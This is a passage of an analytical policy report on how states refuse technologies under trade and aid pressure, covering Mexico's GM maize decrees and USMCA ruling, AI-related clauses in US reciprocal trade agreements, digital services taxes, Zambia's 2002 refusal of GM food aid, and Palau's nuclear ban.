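A state's refusal can depend on what its export customers will accept. In October 2020 Argentina approved HB4, a drought-tolerant GM wheat, but barred its sale until Brazil, the main buyer of Argentine wheat, accepted it. Brazil approved flour made from HB4 in November 2021, and Argentina dropped the condition in May 2022. Zambia's government also considered its export customers when it refused GM food aid in 2002.

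A state can lose its reward for refusing a technology if the technology gets in despite the ban. Canada deregistered a GM flax called Triffid in 2001 because European customers, who bought most of the country's flax, would not accept it. In 2009 European laboratories found traces of Triffid in Canadian shipments, and sales to Europe collapsed. The earlier calculation assumed that leakage does not affect R, which is wrong when the buyer tests shipments. A government rewarded by such a buyer has a strong reason to enforce its ban, unlike one whose patrons only check that the ban is still law.

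### Dependence on one market, and rules about evidence

How much a seller's threat weighs depends first on how much the threatened state sells to the country making it. A rough version is

P = q × s × X × r

where q is the chance that the partner carries out its threat, s is the share of exports it buys, X is exports as a share of national income, and r is the fraction of those sales that would be lost. Take q = 0.25, X = 0.3 and r = 0.05. For Mexico, with s at 0.8, the expected loss is 0.3% of national income. For New Zealand in 1985, with s at 0.14, it is about 0.05%. The same threat is nearly six times heavier for Mexico. The formula ignores how easily exporters can find other buyers, and this probably widens the gap, because butter can go to another country more easily than a part designed for an American car factory.

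Trade treaties can also make refusal harder by requiring a government to justify it with science. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets each government choose its level of protection, but requires it to base its measures on a risk assessment. A WTO panel used this rule against European restrictions on GM crops in 2006. The USMCA, the trade treaty between the United States, Mexico and Canada, contains a similar rule. Such rules favour refusals based on measured harm and are little help to a government that is protecting a way of life, distrusts foreign companies, or would rather wait and see. The WTO agreement allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, but the government must then seek the missing evidence.

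### Mexico's maize decrees

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador issued the first decree on 31 December 2020. It told government agencies to refuse permits for planting GM maize and to phase out both GM grain in the Mexican diet and the herbicide glyphosate by 31 January 2024. It did not make clear whether "diet" included feed for animals that Mexicans eat. That question mattered most to American exporters, because Mexico grows most of the white maize for its tortillas and imports yellow maize mainly for livestock.

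In February 2023, Mexico replaced the first decree with a second that banned GM maize in dough and tortillas immediately. The new decree required agencies to replace GM maize gradually in animal feed and other foods, with no deadline. Mexico had therefore retreated considerably before any tribunal met, but the United States still requested a dispute panel that August.

#### The seven claims and the panel's answer

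The American case left the planting ban alone. It challenged only the tortilla ban and the instruction to replace GM maize elsewhere. According to USTR's *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Biotech Corn* (2024), an announcement by the American trade representative's office, six claims fell under the treaty's chapter on food safety and plant health and one under its chapter on market access. In plain terms, the United States argued that Mexico had

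1. based its measures neither on international standards nor on a suitable risk assessment;
2. gone further than was necessary to protect life or health;
3. disregarded the relevant scientific principles;
4. failed to document an assessment and open it to comment;
5. failed to weigh the available scientific evidence in an assessment;
6. restricted trade more than its chosen level of protection required;
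7. restricted imports that it had promised to admit.

Mexico presented the decree as a defence of health and much else, including native maize, biodiversity, peasant communities and the country's culinary heritage (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S.-Mexico Genetically Engineered Corn Dispute*, 2024). It also argued that Mexicans eat so much maize, with so little processing, that safety studies from elsewhere could not establish whether genetically engineered maize was safe for them.

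The panel of three arbitrators reported on 20 December 2024 and upheld all seven claims. It rejected Mexico's argument that the instruction to replace GM maize gradually was not yet a measure open to challenge. Its central finding was that Mexico had not carried out the risk assessment the treaty requires. Mexico had submitted many studies on GM maize and glyphosate, but together they did not provide an estimate of how likely these varieties are to harm people who eat maize as Mexicans do. The panel also rejected Mexico's appeals to the treaty's exceptions for conservation, public morals and indigenous peoples. Several of the seven findings rest on the same missing assessment, so losing on all seven makes Mexico's case look weaker than it was.

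The decree's ban on GM maize in tortillas also did almost nothing to address Mexico's best-known worry, that GM maize would cross with native varieties. This can happen when somebody sows imported grain, as farmers did in Peru's Piura region, and shiploads of GM feed grain were still crossing Mexico. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested pursuing them through a proper risk assessment.

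#### Imports during the decrees

American maize exports to Mexico kept growing, from roughly $2.7 billion in 2020 to the $5.6 billion that USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* reports for 2024. Higher prices explain some of the increase, but prices did not double, so the tonnage rose too. Mexico's refusal covered almost none of its maize imports from the United States.

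The United States still had reasons to object. In 2021 Mexico's health regulator rejected a new GM maize variety from the seed company Bayer, and American farmers hesitate to plant a variety that their largest foreign customer has not approved. Mexico could also later add a deadline to the instruction that lacked one. And as with New Zealand's ship ban, officials in Washington had to consider how other countries might react.

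#### Repeal, and a ban in the constitution

Mexico had 45 days to comply, until 3 February 2025. Two days later it published an order in the official gazette lifting the restrictions, as Opportimes' *Mexico complies with USMCA ruling on transgenic corn* (2025) reported.

The treaty's penalty can hardly explain how quickly Mexico complied. If Mexico had refused, the United States could have suspended trade benefits "of equivalent effect" to the harm, according to Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report on Mexico's Genetically Engineered Corn*. With exports at a record, the proven harm was small, so the lawful retaliation should have been small too. But on 1 February President Donald Trump had ordered a 25% tariff on Mexican goods over migration and drugs, and on 3 February he postponed it for a month. That threat gave Mexico a strong reason to avoid a dispute over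 corn. The ruling and the threat came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed, though the ruling did give Mexico a respectable way to retreat.

Six weeks later Mexico amended its constitution. The Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2025), published on 17 March, changes articles 4 and 27. The decree requires maize grown in Mexico to be free of genetic modification by techniques such as transgenics, which move genes across natural barriers to reproduction. Two-thirds of each chamber and more than 17 state legislatures approved it, according to LatinNews' *Mexico bans planting of genetically modified corn* (2025). Mexico had long kept GM maize out of its fields in practice, partly through a lawsuit in which judges suspended planting permits in 2013, but the ban is now in the constitution and harder to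 reverse.

### Why the planting ban outlived the import limits

Mexico's amendment wrote into the constitution the part of its GMO corn policy that the United States had not attacked, and gave up the part under attack. The food-policy researcher Wise (2025), in *Mexico's constitutional amendment bans plantings of GMO corn*, presents the amendment as an act of resistance to the ruling. That is partly right, because the amendment was a defiant gesture and the government said openly that it disagreed with the panel.

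The two layers differ most in who loses from the refusal. An import ban would have threatened $5.6 billion a year in American sales and raised the cost of feed for Mexico's own livestock farmers. Under a planting ban, foreign companies lose only the seed sales they might have made, and Mexican growers lose a seed they had never been allowed to use commercially. Both P and G in the sum were therefore large for imports and small for planting. Public feeling was strongest about planting, because people first domesticated maize in Mexico, so H was highest for planting, where the other terms were lowest.

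The legal difference was smaller than it looks, because a planting ban also keeps out a foreign product, seed. The United States might have challenged the ban too but chose not to, so it has survived without a trade panel testing it. Its place in the constitution protects it from a change of government in Mexico but would be no defence under the USMCA.

The amendment also requires the authorities to evaluate any other use of GM maize so that it poses no threat to biosafety, health or the country's "biocultural heritage". A future government could base new import limits on this requirement, and it would be following the panel's advice if it did the risk assessment first.

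### The digital clauses of the reciprocal trade agreements

No treaty obliges a state to produce a risk assessment before it restricts an AI service. Pressure on digital rules comes through other clauses, many of them recent. In April 2025 the United States announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of its trading partners, then offered lower rates in return for concessions. Malaysia and Cambodia signed agreements on these terms on 26 October 2025. By August 2026 there were ten such agreements, including those with Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Taiwan.

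CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) sets out the digital clauses side by side. CCIA lobbies for technology companies and wants the clauses to reach as far as possible, so the limits it concedes are more believable.

| Clause | States bound | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | All ten, though Bangladesh only for digital products | Measures that discriminate against American digital services or products |
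| Other services | Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Jordan, Taiwan | Treating American suppliers worse than domestic or other foreign ones, in most cases only through new barriers |
| Other services, stricter form | Ecuador | New barriers that restrict American suppliers |
| Technology and source code | All ten | Making access to a company's source code or other proprietary knowledge a condition of doing business |
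| Digital services taxes | All ten | Taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact" |
| Electronic transmissions | All ten | Customs duties on software and other content sent electronically |
| Data transfers | Eight, not Argentina or Bangladesh | Blocking the transfer of business data across "trusted borders" |

#### What the clauses mean for AI rules

The main texts of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* and the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Kingdom of Cambodia* do not mention AI. Their effect on an AI rule depends on how the rule is drafted.

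Some restrictions look safe. If Malaysia banned AI companions for children regardless of who made them, the ban would not be discriminatory. A footnote adds that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest", and the Cambodian text has no equivalent. Governments also remain free to keep AI out of their own offices and schools, because a rule about what a ministry buys is not a condition of doing business in the country. The technology clauses for Malaysia, Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador and Indonesia explicitly exempt government procurement.

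Other restrictions are plainly forbidden. None of the ten could shut out American chatbots to protect a national one, or require every foreign developer to hand over its model's code before entering the market. The phrase "other proprietary knowledge" probably extends this second ban to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A regulator may still demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection. A state can therefore examine a model that worries it, but would find it hard to defend a standing licensing system based on full access.

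The difficult case is a general ban that applies to everybody but hurts only foreigners. Suppose Cambodia prohibited all frontier AI services. It has no frontier developer of its own, so every company shut out would be foreign and most would be American. The tax clause covers this kind of case with the words "in law or in fact", which extend it to neutral rules with unequal effects. The digital services clause lacks those words. Cambodia could argue that the drafters left them out on purpose, and the United States could reply that discrimination has always included discrimination in fact. Ecuador's position is weaker because its services clause does not depend on how other suppliers are treated. A new barrier that restricts American companies breaches the clause even if everyone else faces the same barrier.

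Malaysia is exposed differently, because its services clause imports any commitment on services that it has made, or will make, to any other country outside the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. CCIA's summary mentions only future commitments, but the treaty text also covers existing ones. Some trade agreements forbid limits on the number of suppliers in sectors that a government has opened, and a complete ban can count as a limit of zero. The WTO's appeal judges reached this conclusion in 2005 about an American ban on online gambling, in a case that Antigua and Barbuda brought.

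The United States kept its ban on a foreign digital service after losing that case. The WTO authorised Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a sum that the world's largest economy could ignore. Mexico, by contrast, gave way within seven weeks of losing its case. A treaty rule is effective when the winning state can inflict significant economic losses on the losing one.

#### Clauses that require a refusal

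The agreements also require partners to keep some technology out. If the United States restricts a good or service from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree a timetable for one. An American ban on a Chinese AI service could therefore become a Malaysian ban. Malaysia must also align with all American export controls in force, including those on advanced AI chips. Cambodia's obligations are weaker. It must follow import restrictions only in ways that respect its "sovereign interests", and it considers export controls case by case. Malaysia thus has less freedom both to refuse American AI and to accept Chinese competitors.

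Argentina may face pressure from opposite sides. Its agreement with the United States requires it to recognise that country as protecting personal data adequately. The European Union has for two decades let personal data flow freely to Argentina, on the condition that Argentine law protects it well, including when companies pass it on elsewhere. If European regulators came to see Argentina's promise to the United States as a gap in that protection, Argentina would have to choose between keeping the promise and keeping the free flow of data from Europe.

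#### Which agreements are in force

Each of the ten agreements takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. Cambodia's then takes effect immediately, Taiwan's the next day, and the rest after five to 90 days. CCIA describes all ten as binding commitments but lists these conditions rather than dates of entry into force, so a signature alone does not show that any clause is in effect.

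Argentina's trade agreement with the United States was not in force in the autumn of 2026. On 27 August, the United States asked Argentina to put the February accord through Congress (Silva, *Washington Presses Argentina to Ratify the US Trade Agreement*, 2026). The two governments then had to rewrite it because an American court had struck down the reciprocal tariffs it was based on, and in mid-October it was still awaiting ratification (The Rio Times, *Argentina Trade Deal Gets a US Rewrite*, 2026). Thailand is further behind, with its agreement unsigned as of 17 November (International Business Times, *Trump Announces Thailand Tariff Pledge. $2.6 Billion In Farm Deals*, 2026).

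Enforcement is much less formal than under the USMCA, with no neutral panel. A party that thinks the other has broken a promise "may review the terms" and act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Bangladesh accepted the most explicit penalty, which lets the United States restore the April 2025 tariff rate, although the court's decision has made that threat doubtful. Either side can leave the Malaysian or Cambodian agreement with about six months' notice.

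### Tariff threats over digital taxes

Digital services taxes are the best available evidence of how states respond when the United States threatens them over a digital policy. These taxes fall on the local revenue of large online companies, most of them American. A tax does not keep a technology out, as a refusal would, but a dispute over an AI restriction would involve the same parties and the same trade threats.

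In 2019 the United States proposed duties of up to 100% on French wine, cheese and handbags after France introduced its tax. In June 2021 it announced 25% duties on goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey, but immediately suspended them while countries negotiated a global tax deal. It collected none of these duties, and all seven countries kept their taxes for the time being. The second Trump administration resumed the threats in February 2025, and the table shows the results. Its export shares are approximate and cover goods in 2024.

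| State | Exports going to the US | Tax | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 76% | 3%, first payments due 30 June 2025 | Abandoned on 29 June |
| India | 18% | Levies of 2% and 6% | Abolished in August 2024 and April 2025 |
| Britain | 16% | 2% since 2020 | Kept |
| New Zealand | 12% | 3%, in a bill of 2023 | Bill withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Austria | 8–9% | 5% on online advertising since 2020 | Kept |
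| France | 8% | 3% since 2019 | Kept |

Canada, by far the most dependent on the American market, gave way fastest, dropping its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025. Among the other countries, dependence doesn't predict who gave way. India and Britain depend on the American market to a similar degree and made opposite choices. New Zealand withdrew its tax, while some less dependent and some slightly more dependent countries kept theirs.

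Timing separates these cases better than trade shares do. Britain, Austria and France had collected their taxes for years, and their finance ministries relied on the money. Canada had not yet received a payment, and New Zealand had not yet passed its law, so each gave up only expected revenue. India is an exception because it had been collecting one of its levies since 2016, though it dropped the other before Trump returned to office. EU membership may also have helped Austria and France, because the European Commission negotiates on trade for all member states.

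New Zealand kept the ship ban even when it lost its alliance with the United States, but Washington had ruled out trade penalties. Forty years later, New Zealand withdrew the tax bill without any public ultimatum. Its revenue minister said the government preferred a global solution. This may be true, but the government was also hoping for a low American tariff, which gave it an obvious second reason to withdraw the bill.

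In the agreements, states also promised to give up digital policies they had already adopted. Malaysia promised to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6% of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund, and to drop an order that would have routed internet address lookups through local servers. Indonesia promised not to make American platforms pay for domestic news. An AI regulator might want to impose similar conditions on foreign technology companies, though none of these three policies was an AI rule.

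### Threats that nobody carries out

A sceptic could argue that small states are giving in to empty threats, and that those that hold out, as France and Austria did, face no consequences. The United States never collected the duties it announced over digital taxes in 2019 and 2021. A court removed the basis of the reciprocal tariffs, and at least one of the resulting agreements has no legal force.

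Sitting still often worked, as the sceptic says, but unexecuted threats are weak evidence that threats fail, because a government has no need to carry out a threat that has succeeded. Canada dropped its digital services tax under such a threat. The parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sold roughly C$590 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Suppose that new tariffs would have cut those sales by 5%, about C$30 billion, and that half of this would have been lost income. Keeping the tax was then worthwhile only if the government put the chance of the tariffs below about 9%, so a finance minister could have been right to yield even while thinking the threat was probably a bluff.

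Canada gained little by giving way, however. On 1 August 2025, a month after it dropped the tax, the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the USMCA's terms from 25% to 35%. Nearly all of the reciprocal agreements allow for such treatment, stating that nothing in them prevents additional tariffs for reasons such as national security or unfair trade. The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) reported on 26 November that Washington had proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners after an eight-month investigation. South Korea and India are among them, although both had already reached preliminary deals with the United States, and South Korea's included promises about how it would treat American digital companies. The new duties may only be meant to restore what the court struck down. Even so, if dropping an AI restriction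 would not reduce P at all, the threat gives a government no reason to drop it.

Smaller states can also resist by complying loosely. A government can sign a trade agreement, get the lower tariff, and take a long time over the paperwork, and the Argentine case suggests that Washington's first response is a reminder. This works best for rules that a state already has. A ministry that wants a new AI restriction has to argue for it against a trade ministry that can point to the signed agreement, and the restriction may never reach a public draft. The EU, by contrast, delayed its AI Act publicly, during a period of American complaints about European digital rules, so others can argue about what caused the delay.

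A state that doesn't depend on aid can also delay more easily. Tariffs take months to put pressure on a government because they work indirectly, through exporters who lose orders and voters who lose jobs. A donor that pays for a country's food or budget can apply pressure much faster by withholding the next shipment or payment.

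## Dependence on aid

On 16 August 2002 the Zambian government suspended the import and distribution of food aid that might contain GM maize. Nearly three million Zambians, more than a quarter of the population, were short of food, and most of the aid offered came from the United States, where GM and ordinary maize are usually shipped mixed together. Zambia maintained its refusal throughout the crisis. Palau, a Pacific state of about 14,000 people, banned nuclear weapons in its first constitution but in 1992 exempted its main donor, also the United States.

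Aid gives outsiders a different kind of leverage from trade. In its trade dispute, Mexico could argue its case before a panel, and a treaty capped the lawful penalty. A donor can stop giving, or offer only one kind of aid, without breaking any rule. The recipient is also weakest when the offer arrives, because hungry households cannot wait. Donors are under pressure too, because few want to be seen withholding food from starving people. The pressure on Zambia came mostly from the form of the offer, which was largely maize that its government did not want.

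A rough version of the penalty is

P = q × A × (1 − f)

where A is the aid at stake as a share of the government's budget, q is the chance that the donor withholds it, and f is the fraction that other donors replace in time. With A at 20% and q at 0.8, the expected loss is 16% of the budget if nobody steps in, and 1.6% if others replace nine-tenths. A reward that a donor offers only to states that give up a refusal works the same way, so it also belongs in P.

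### Zambia's decision in 2002

Dry spells in the south and floods elsewhere had damaged Zambia's harvest, and five neighbouring countries were also short of food. GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2003), an inquiry by the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that 15.3 million people were at risk across the six countries. In July 2002, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) appealed for $507 million of food.

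WFP and American officials told the Zambian government in February and March that the aid shipments would probably contain GM maize, and in June Zambia's vice president said the country would gladly take the maize that Zimbabwe had turned down. Then a public debate began, with strong support from the main opposition, and the government suspended the aid after a six-hour public meeting in August.

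The head of USAID, the American aid agency, responded by inviting seven Zambian scientists to the United States. They went in September, then visited South Africa and several European countries. The scientists reported that GM maize was likely to erode local varieties, that its safety as food was unsettled, and that planting it might harm exports of baby corn, honey and organic food to Europe. On 29 October the government accepted their advice and made the refusal final.

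GAO sent the scientists' report to seven biotechnology experts. On health, two thought it fair and accurate, two disagreed and three gave no answer. On the environment, three thought it fair and accurate, two disagreed, one was unsure and one gave no answer. Most agreed that GM and ordinary maize would crossbreed, but they disagreed on whether this justified a ban.

One health argument was about how much maize Zambians eat, and Mexico later made the same argument about its own people. Critics of the aid added that nobody had tested GM maize on malnourished people. Unlike Mexico, Zambia faced no panel that required a risk assessment, so a few weeks of travel and one report were enough to support its refusal. A state does not have to prove its case to refuse a gift, and this is one of the few ways in which dependence on aid leaves a government freer than dependence on trade.

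The scientists' reasons do not fully explain the government's decisions, however. Milled grain cannot be planted, so milling removes most of the danger to local varieties and exports, but Zambia refused milled GM maize too. Only the health argument explains that refusal, and President Levy Mwanawasa relied on it, saying he would not let his people serve as guinea pigs. Yet Zambia had accepted American maize for years before 2002, and some of it was almost certainly GM.

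#### Five neighbours and a disputed tonnage

Accounts differ on whether any government besides Zambia refused. *Feeding the famine* (Zerbe 2004), a critical study of American food aid, first lists Malawi, Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe as having rejected GM maize, but later explains that all but Zambia accepted it once South Africa agreed to mill it. This report therefore classes those three as having restricted GM maize and only Zambia as having refused it. The table combines Zerbe's account with GAO's figures for American food aid of all kinds from April 2002 to March 2003.

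| Country | People at risk | Position on GM maize | American food aid, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 7.2 million | Turned whole grain away twice, then accepted it for milling | 215,406 |
| Malawi | 3.6 million | Asked for milling but rarely insisted | 151,495 |
| Zambia | 2.8 million | Refused it whole or milled | 74,500 |
| Lesotho | 760,000 | Asked for milling; accounts differ on whether it gave way | 27,760 |
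| Mozambique | 650,000 | Accepted it milled | 19,790 |
| Swaziland | 300,000 | No objection | 15,542 |

Enforcement of the milling rules varied widely. Malawi milled only small quantities and never let the rule delay a delivery, so leakage was close to total. Zimbabwe enforced its rule, and at one point more than 80,000 tonnes of maize were waiting in foreign ports for Zimbabwean permits. By late February 2003, WFP had milled over 41,000 tonnes inside the country. WFP estimated that milling in South Africa added up to $80 a tonne, and the flour kept for three months, compared with twelve for whole grain. In the sum set out earlier, Zimbabwe had a high E and a low L, and Malawi had the reverse.

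Zerbe attributes the easy acceptance in Swaziland and Lesotho to their reliance on duty-free access to the American market. If that is right, trade pressure and aid pressure worked together there, although neither country had much GM-free farming to protect.

Sources also disagree about how much Zambia turned down. The dpa news report *UN aid agency donates GM-free food aid to Zambia* (2003) describes 50,000 tonnes as ordered out of the country. GAO gives 76,000 tonnes, of which 19,000 were already in Zambian stores and 57,000 were still to come. GAO's figure is better because it separates grain that had to leave from grain that never arrived. It comes from American officials, who had a reason to stress the size of the loss but had also shipped the grain. WFP estimates that a tonne of cereal feeds 60 people for a month, so 76,000 tonnes would have fed about 1.5 million people for three months.

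#### Who filled the gap

In July 2002, early in the crisis, the United States accounted for 73% of the food that donors had confirmed for WFP's regional operation. The European Union confirmed its first contribution, about 140,000 tonnes, in October, the month of Zambia's final decision. By March 2003 South Africa had added 100,000 tonnes, and the American share had fallen to 37%. But deliveries lagged behind promises, and American grain still made up about two-thirds of the food aid that reached the region over the whole year.

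In January 2003 WFP announced 80,000 tonnes of non-GM food for Zambia, slightly more than the country had refused. Some of the replacement food came from the United States, which sent Zambia all 15,000 tonnes of its sorghum for the six countries and 15,000 of its 25,000 tonnes of bulgur wheat. USAID officials told GAO that supplies of both were limited, so the United States could probably not have done the same for Zimbabwe.

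So f, measured in tonnes, was about 1. But it was well below 1 in the critical months, because the replacement was not announced until five months after the suspension. In a survey covering August to December 2002, 78% of Zambian households had cut the number of meals they ate, and 58% had gone without food for a whole day. It is unclear how much of this was due to the refusal, because more than 60% of people in Malawi, which took the maize, were also eating less, and donors as a group gave 18% less than WFP needed between July and December.

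Nobody recorded a famine. Surveys of young children around the turn of the year, in selected districts of Zambia, Malawi, Mozambique and Swaziland, mostly found acute malnutrition of 2% to 8%, below the 10% to 15% that marks a severe food crisis. Similar surveys earlier in the crisis could not rule out hunger deaths in some local areas, and they left out adults, who in Malawi were eating less than their children. The evidence is therefore consistent with the refusal having done little harm or having caused deaths that nobody recorded.

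Zambia later formalized its emergency decision. A Biosafety Act of 2007 created an authority that judges applications one at a time, and the authority has since let companies import some processed foods with GM ingredients. By 2024 it had not licensed any GM crop for commercial planting. Zambia's policy is now roughly the same as that of Peru and Switzerland, which allow some GM food but no commercial planting, though its original refusal was much broader.

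### Whose interests the donors were serving

Political scientist Noah Zerbe argues that American food aid in 2002 had little to do with hunger, and that the United States wanted to dispose of surplus maize, open African markets to biotech seed, and isolate Europe, which had approved no new GM crop since 1998. Robert Paarlberg, also a political scientist, makes nearly the opposite case in *Starved for Science* (2008), arguing that Europe kept GM crops out of Africa through its aid money, the advice of UN agencies, campaign groups, the preferences of its food buyers, and its influence on educated Africans.

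Zerbe's best evidence is what the United States refused to do. It would not give cash, although Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize, more than the region lacked. It also would not promise to mill all its grain. In June and July 2002, American officials planned to make governments that demanded special treatment, such as milling, pay for it. They told GAO that milling in America would double the cost of the aid, and that agreeing to it might suggest that unmilled maize was unsafe. The first objection is about feeding people, but the second supports Zerbe directly because it is about a product's reputation.

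Other parts of Zerbe's case are weaker. American maize sales to the European Union fell from $305 million in 1995 to $2 million in 2001, but Zerbe concedes that food aid could absorb only a small part of the surplus. The United States had given food in kind for almost fifty years, so it needed no new motive to do so again. It also sent the region 77,000 tonnes of maize that was already ground, most of it to Zimbabwe, which makes little sense if the purpose was to get GM seed into African fields. The region was also not free of GM maize, since South Africa grew some.

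Some evidence supports Paarlberg. The Zambian scientists listed European buyers among their reasons, and their tour included several European countries. There is also evidence of influence through the UN. In the summer of 2002 the head of the UN's food and agriculture agency wrongly advised that an international treaty recommended milling GM food aid. The agency issued a correction after American complaints, but its representatives in Malawi and then in Zimbabwe repeated the mistake. Zerbe also reports in a footnote that Zambia's stand attracted more European aid, which made the stand easier to keep.

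The European Commission's office in Zambia published a statement on 28 August, two months before the final decision, which suggests that Brussels was not trying to keep GM maize out of the country. The office said European scientists had found no evidence that the GM maize they had assessed harmed people, and that growing GM maize would not affect a country's right to sell other farm products to the EU. American officials complained that the statement came late and was too mild, and private European buyers could still be stricter than the law. Canada's flax growers later lost their European sales over traces of a GM variety, so Zambian worries about baby corn, which is itself maize, had some basis.

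Zerbe and Paarlberg both think European markets mattered to African governments. Zerbe sees a sensible strategy by poor countries that cannot compete with subsidised American farmers, while Paarlberg sees rich people imposing their tastes on the hungry. Neither account explains why the six governments behaved so differently. Malawi and Mozambique also relied on European donors and sold to European buyers, and the United States wanted the same thing from all six, so part of the explanation must lie inside Zambia. Zerbe suggests that maize farmers played a part, because by late 2002 they expected a surplus and feared that American grain would arrive at harvest time and push down their prices.

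Donors on both sides of the transatlantic quarrel had their own interests, and this helped Zambia. Its refusal was valuable to a donor that could offer grain or money, whereas Palau had no second patron with a similar interest in its refusal.

### Palau and the three-quarters rule

The United States had administered Palau since 1947 as part of a UN trust territory, under an agreement that let it build bases there. In 1979 a convention of Palauans drafted a constitution for self-government. The text, which Constitute Project's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)* (1981) reproduces, bans using, testing, storing or disposing of nuclear weapons, nuclear power plants or their waste in Palau unless three-quarters of those voting approve it in a referendum on that specific question. Treaties that authorise nuclear, chemical or biological weapons need the same majority.

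*The Last Trusteeship* (Slocum, 1990), a legal study of the dispute, describes how hard the United States tried to stop this. Its ambassador cabled the convention that the clause might keep American warships out and would cause problems "of the utmost gravity". The delegates kept the clause, and in July 1979 92% of voters approved the constitution. Palau's legislature, afraid of losing its agreement with Washington, then cancelled the result by repealing the law behind the convention. A new commission wrote a version that let American nuclear ships through, but only 31% of voters approved it in October. The legislature restored the original wording, and in July 1980 78% approved it.

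The 92% vote was on a whole constitution, so it overstates how many people cared about nuclear weapons. The October vote comes closer to testing support for the ban, because voters knew that Washington had declared the first draft incompatible with the agreement it was offering.

#### What the Compact allowed

That agreement was the Compact of Free Association, which made Palau self-governing and gave the United States responsibility for its defence. The text published by the U.S. Department of the Interior closes Palau to the armed forces of every other country unless the United States invites them, and requires Palau to provide sites that the American military asks for. Section 324, on nuclear weapons, was a compromise. It does not allow the United States to "use, test, store or dispose of" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in Palau, but it does allow the United States to operate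 ships and aircraft there that run on nuclear power or can carry nuclear weapons, without confirming or denying whether any weapons are on board. New Zealand had turned away the *Buchanan* over this practice of neither confirming nor denying.

Palau's highest court ruled in September 1986 that the compromise did not work. The judges found the constitution's words "use" and "store" unclear, so they read the records of the convention. Everyone in the debate, including the American ambassador, had assumed the ban covered passing warships. The Compact therefore needed three-quarters of the vote. It had received 72.19% in February, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Not Enough Voters Approved Pact With U.S., Palau Tribunal Rules."

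| Vote on the Compact | In favour | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | 62% | Only 53% approved a separate question on nuclear materials, and a court found the Compact not approved |
| September 1984 | 67% | The two governments rewrote the nuclear section |
| February 1986 | 72% | The court required 75% |
| December 1986 | 65% | No approval |
| June 1987 | 67% | The president sent most government workers home |
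| August 1987 | 73% | The court struck down an attempt to lower the threshold |
| February 1990 | 61% | No approval |
| November 1993 | 68% | Approved under a new threshold |

A majority backed the Compact in all eight votes. American money had won over most Palauans by 1983, but the constitution allowed a minority of 27% to 39% to hold up the agreement for the next decade. Two neighbouring parts of the trust territory, which had no such rule, approved similar compacts with 79% and 58% of the vote, and those took effect in 1986.

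#### Debt, layoffs and violence

U.S. federal funds provided more than half of the Palauan government's revenue in the late 1980s, according to GAO's *U.S. Trust Territory* (1989), a report to Congress on Palau's finances. The Compact would bring an estimated $478 million over 15 years, including $148 million in the first year. Palau had also taken on $44 million of debt for a power plant. It had not sought competing bids for the plant, and the firm it chose made questionable payments to Palauan officials.

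Immediately after the June 1987 vote fell short, President Lazarus Salii put about two-thirds of the government's workforce on leave for three months, citing a lack of money. Many of the workers blamed the activists who had gone to court. Death threats and fire bombings followed, and the chief justice withdrew from a case about the Compact after threats to his family. The night before a hearing in September, somebody murdered the father of one of the Compact's opponents. Two days later, the women who had brought the case withdrew it. A judge later found that violence and intimidation had caused the withdrawal and let them start again, and they won in August 1988.

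The attackers were Palauans, and nothing in either account suggests that American officials encouraged them. Aid had worked indirectly, by giving a large part of the population a personal stake in ending the refusal. The United States left its offer open and kept declining any agreement without the rights for its ships. In *Wong v Nakamura* (1994), opponents argued before the Supreme Court of Palau that the United States had coerced the country economically. The judges dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had produced no evidence that economic pressure had swayed a single voter, and their own lawyer had conceded that he could not prove it. The ruling concerned individual votes, so it leaves open whether Palau would have voted eight times if it could have paid its own bills.

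#### How the threshold fell

The drafters had made the ban very hard to waive but much easier to amend. A waiver needed three-quarters of the votes. An ordinary amendment needed a simple majority of the votes at a general election, plus a majority in three-quarters of Palau's 16 states. The government tried an amendment in August 1987 and won about 70% or more of the vote, but the court threw it out because the government had skipped steps the constitution requires. In November 1992 voters properly passed an amendment, through a ballot initiative, that let a simple majority approve the Compact. Voters approved the Compact a year later, and it took effect in October 1994.

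The amendment suspends the nuclear clauses only for the Compact and only while the Compact runs. It keeps them "for all other purposes". Palau still bans nuclear power plants, and it bans nuclear weapons from every country except the United States, its donor.

The years of delay won Palau better terms, although the minority's veto did not keep the ships out. A supplementary agreement in 1989 added $9.3 million, raised the compensation for land that the American military might use, and let Palau pay off the power plant with Compact money. In 1993 the American secretary of state gave written assurances about land use and the nuclear section.

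Palauans can end the Compact by a majority vote, but its defence provisions would stay in force until its fiftieth anniversary, in 2044. The American financial commitments would also survive, and Palau can enforce them in an American court. A donor bound in this way can no longer threaten to stop paying, so it applies most of its pressure before the agreement is signed.

### Why one refusal held

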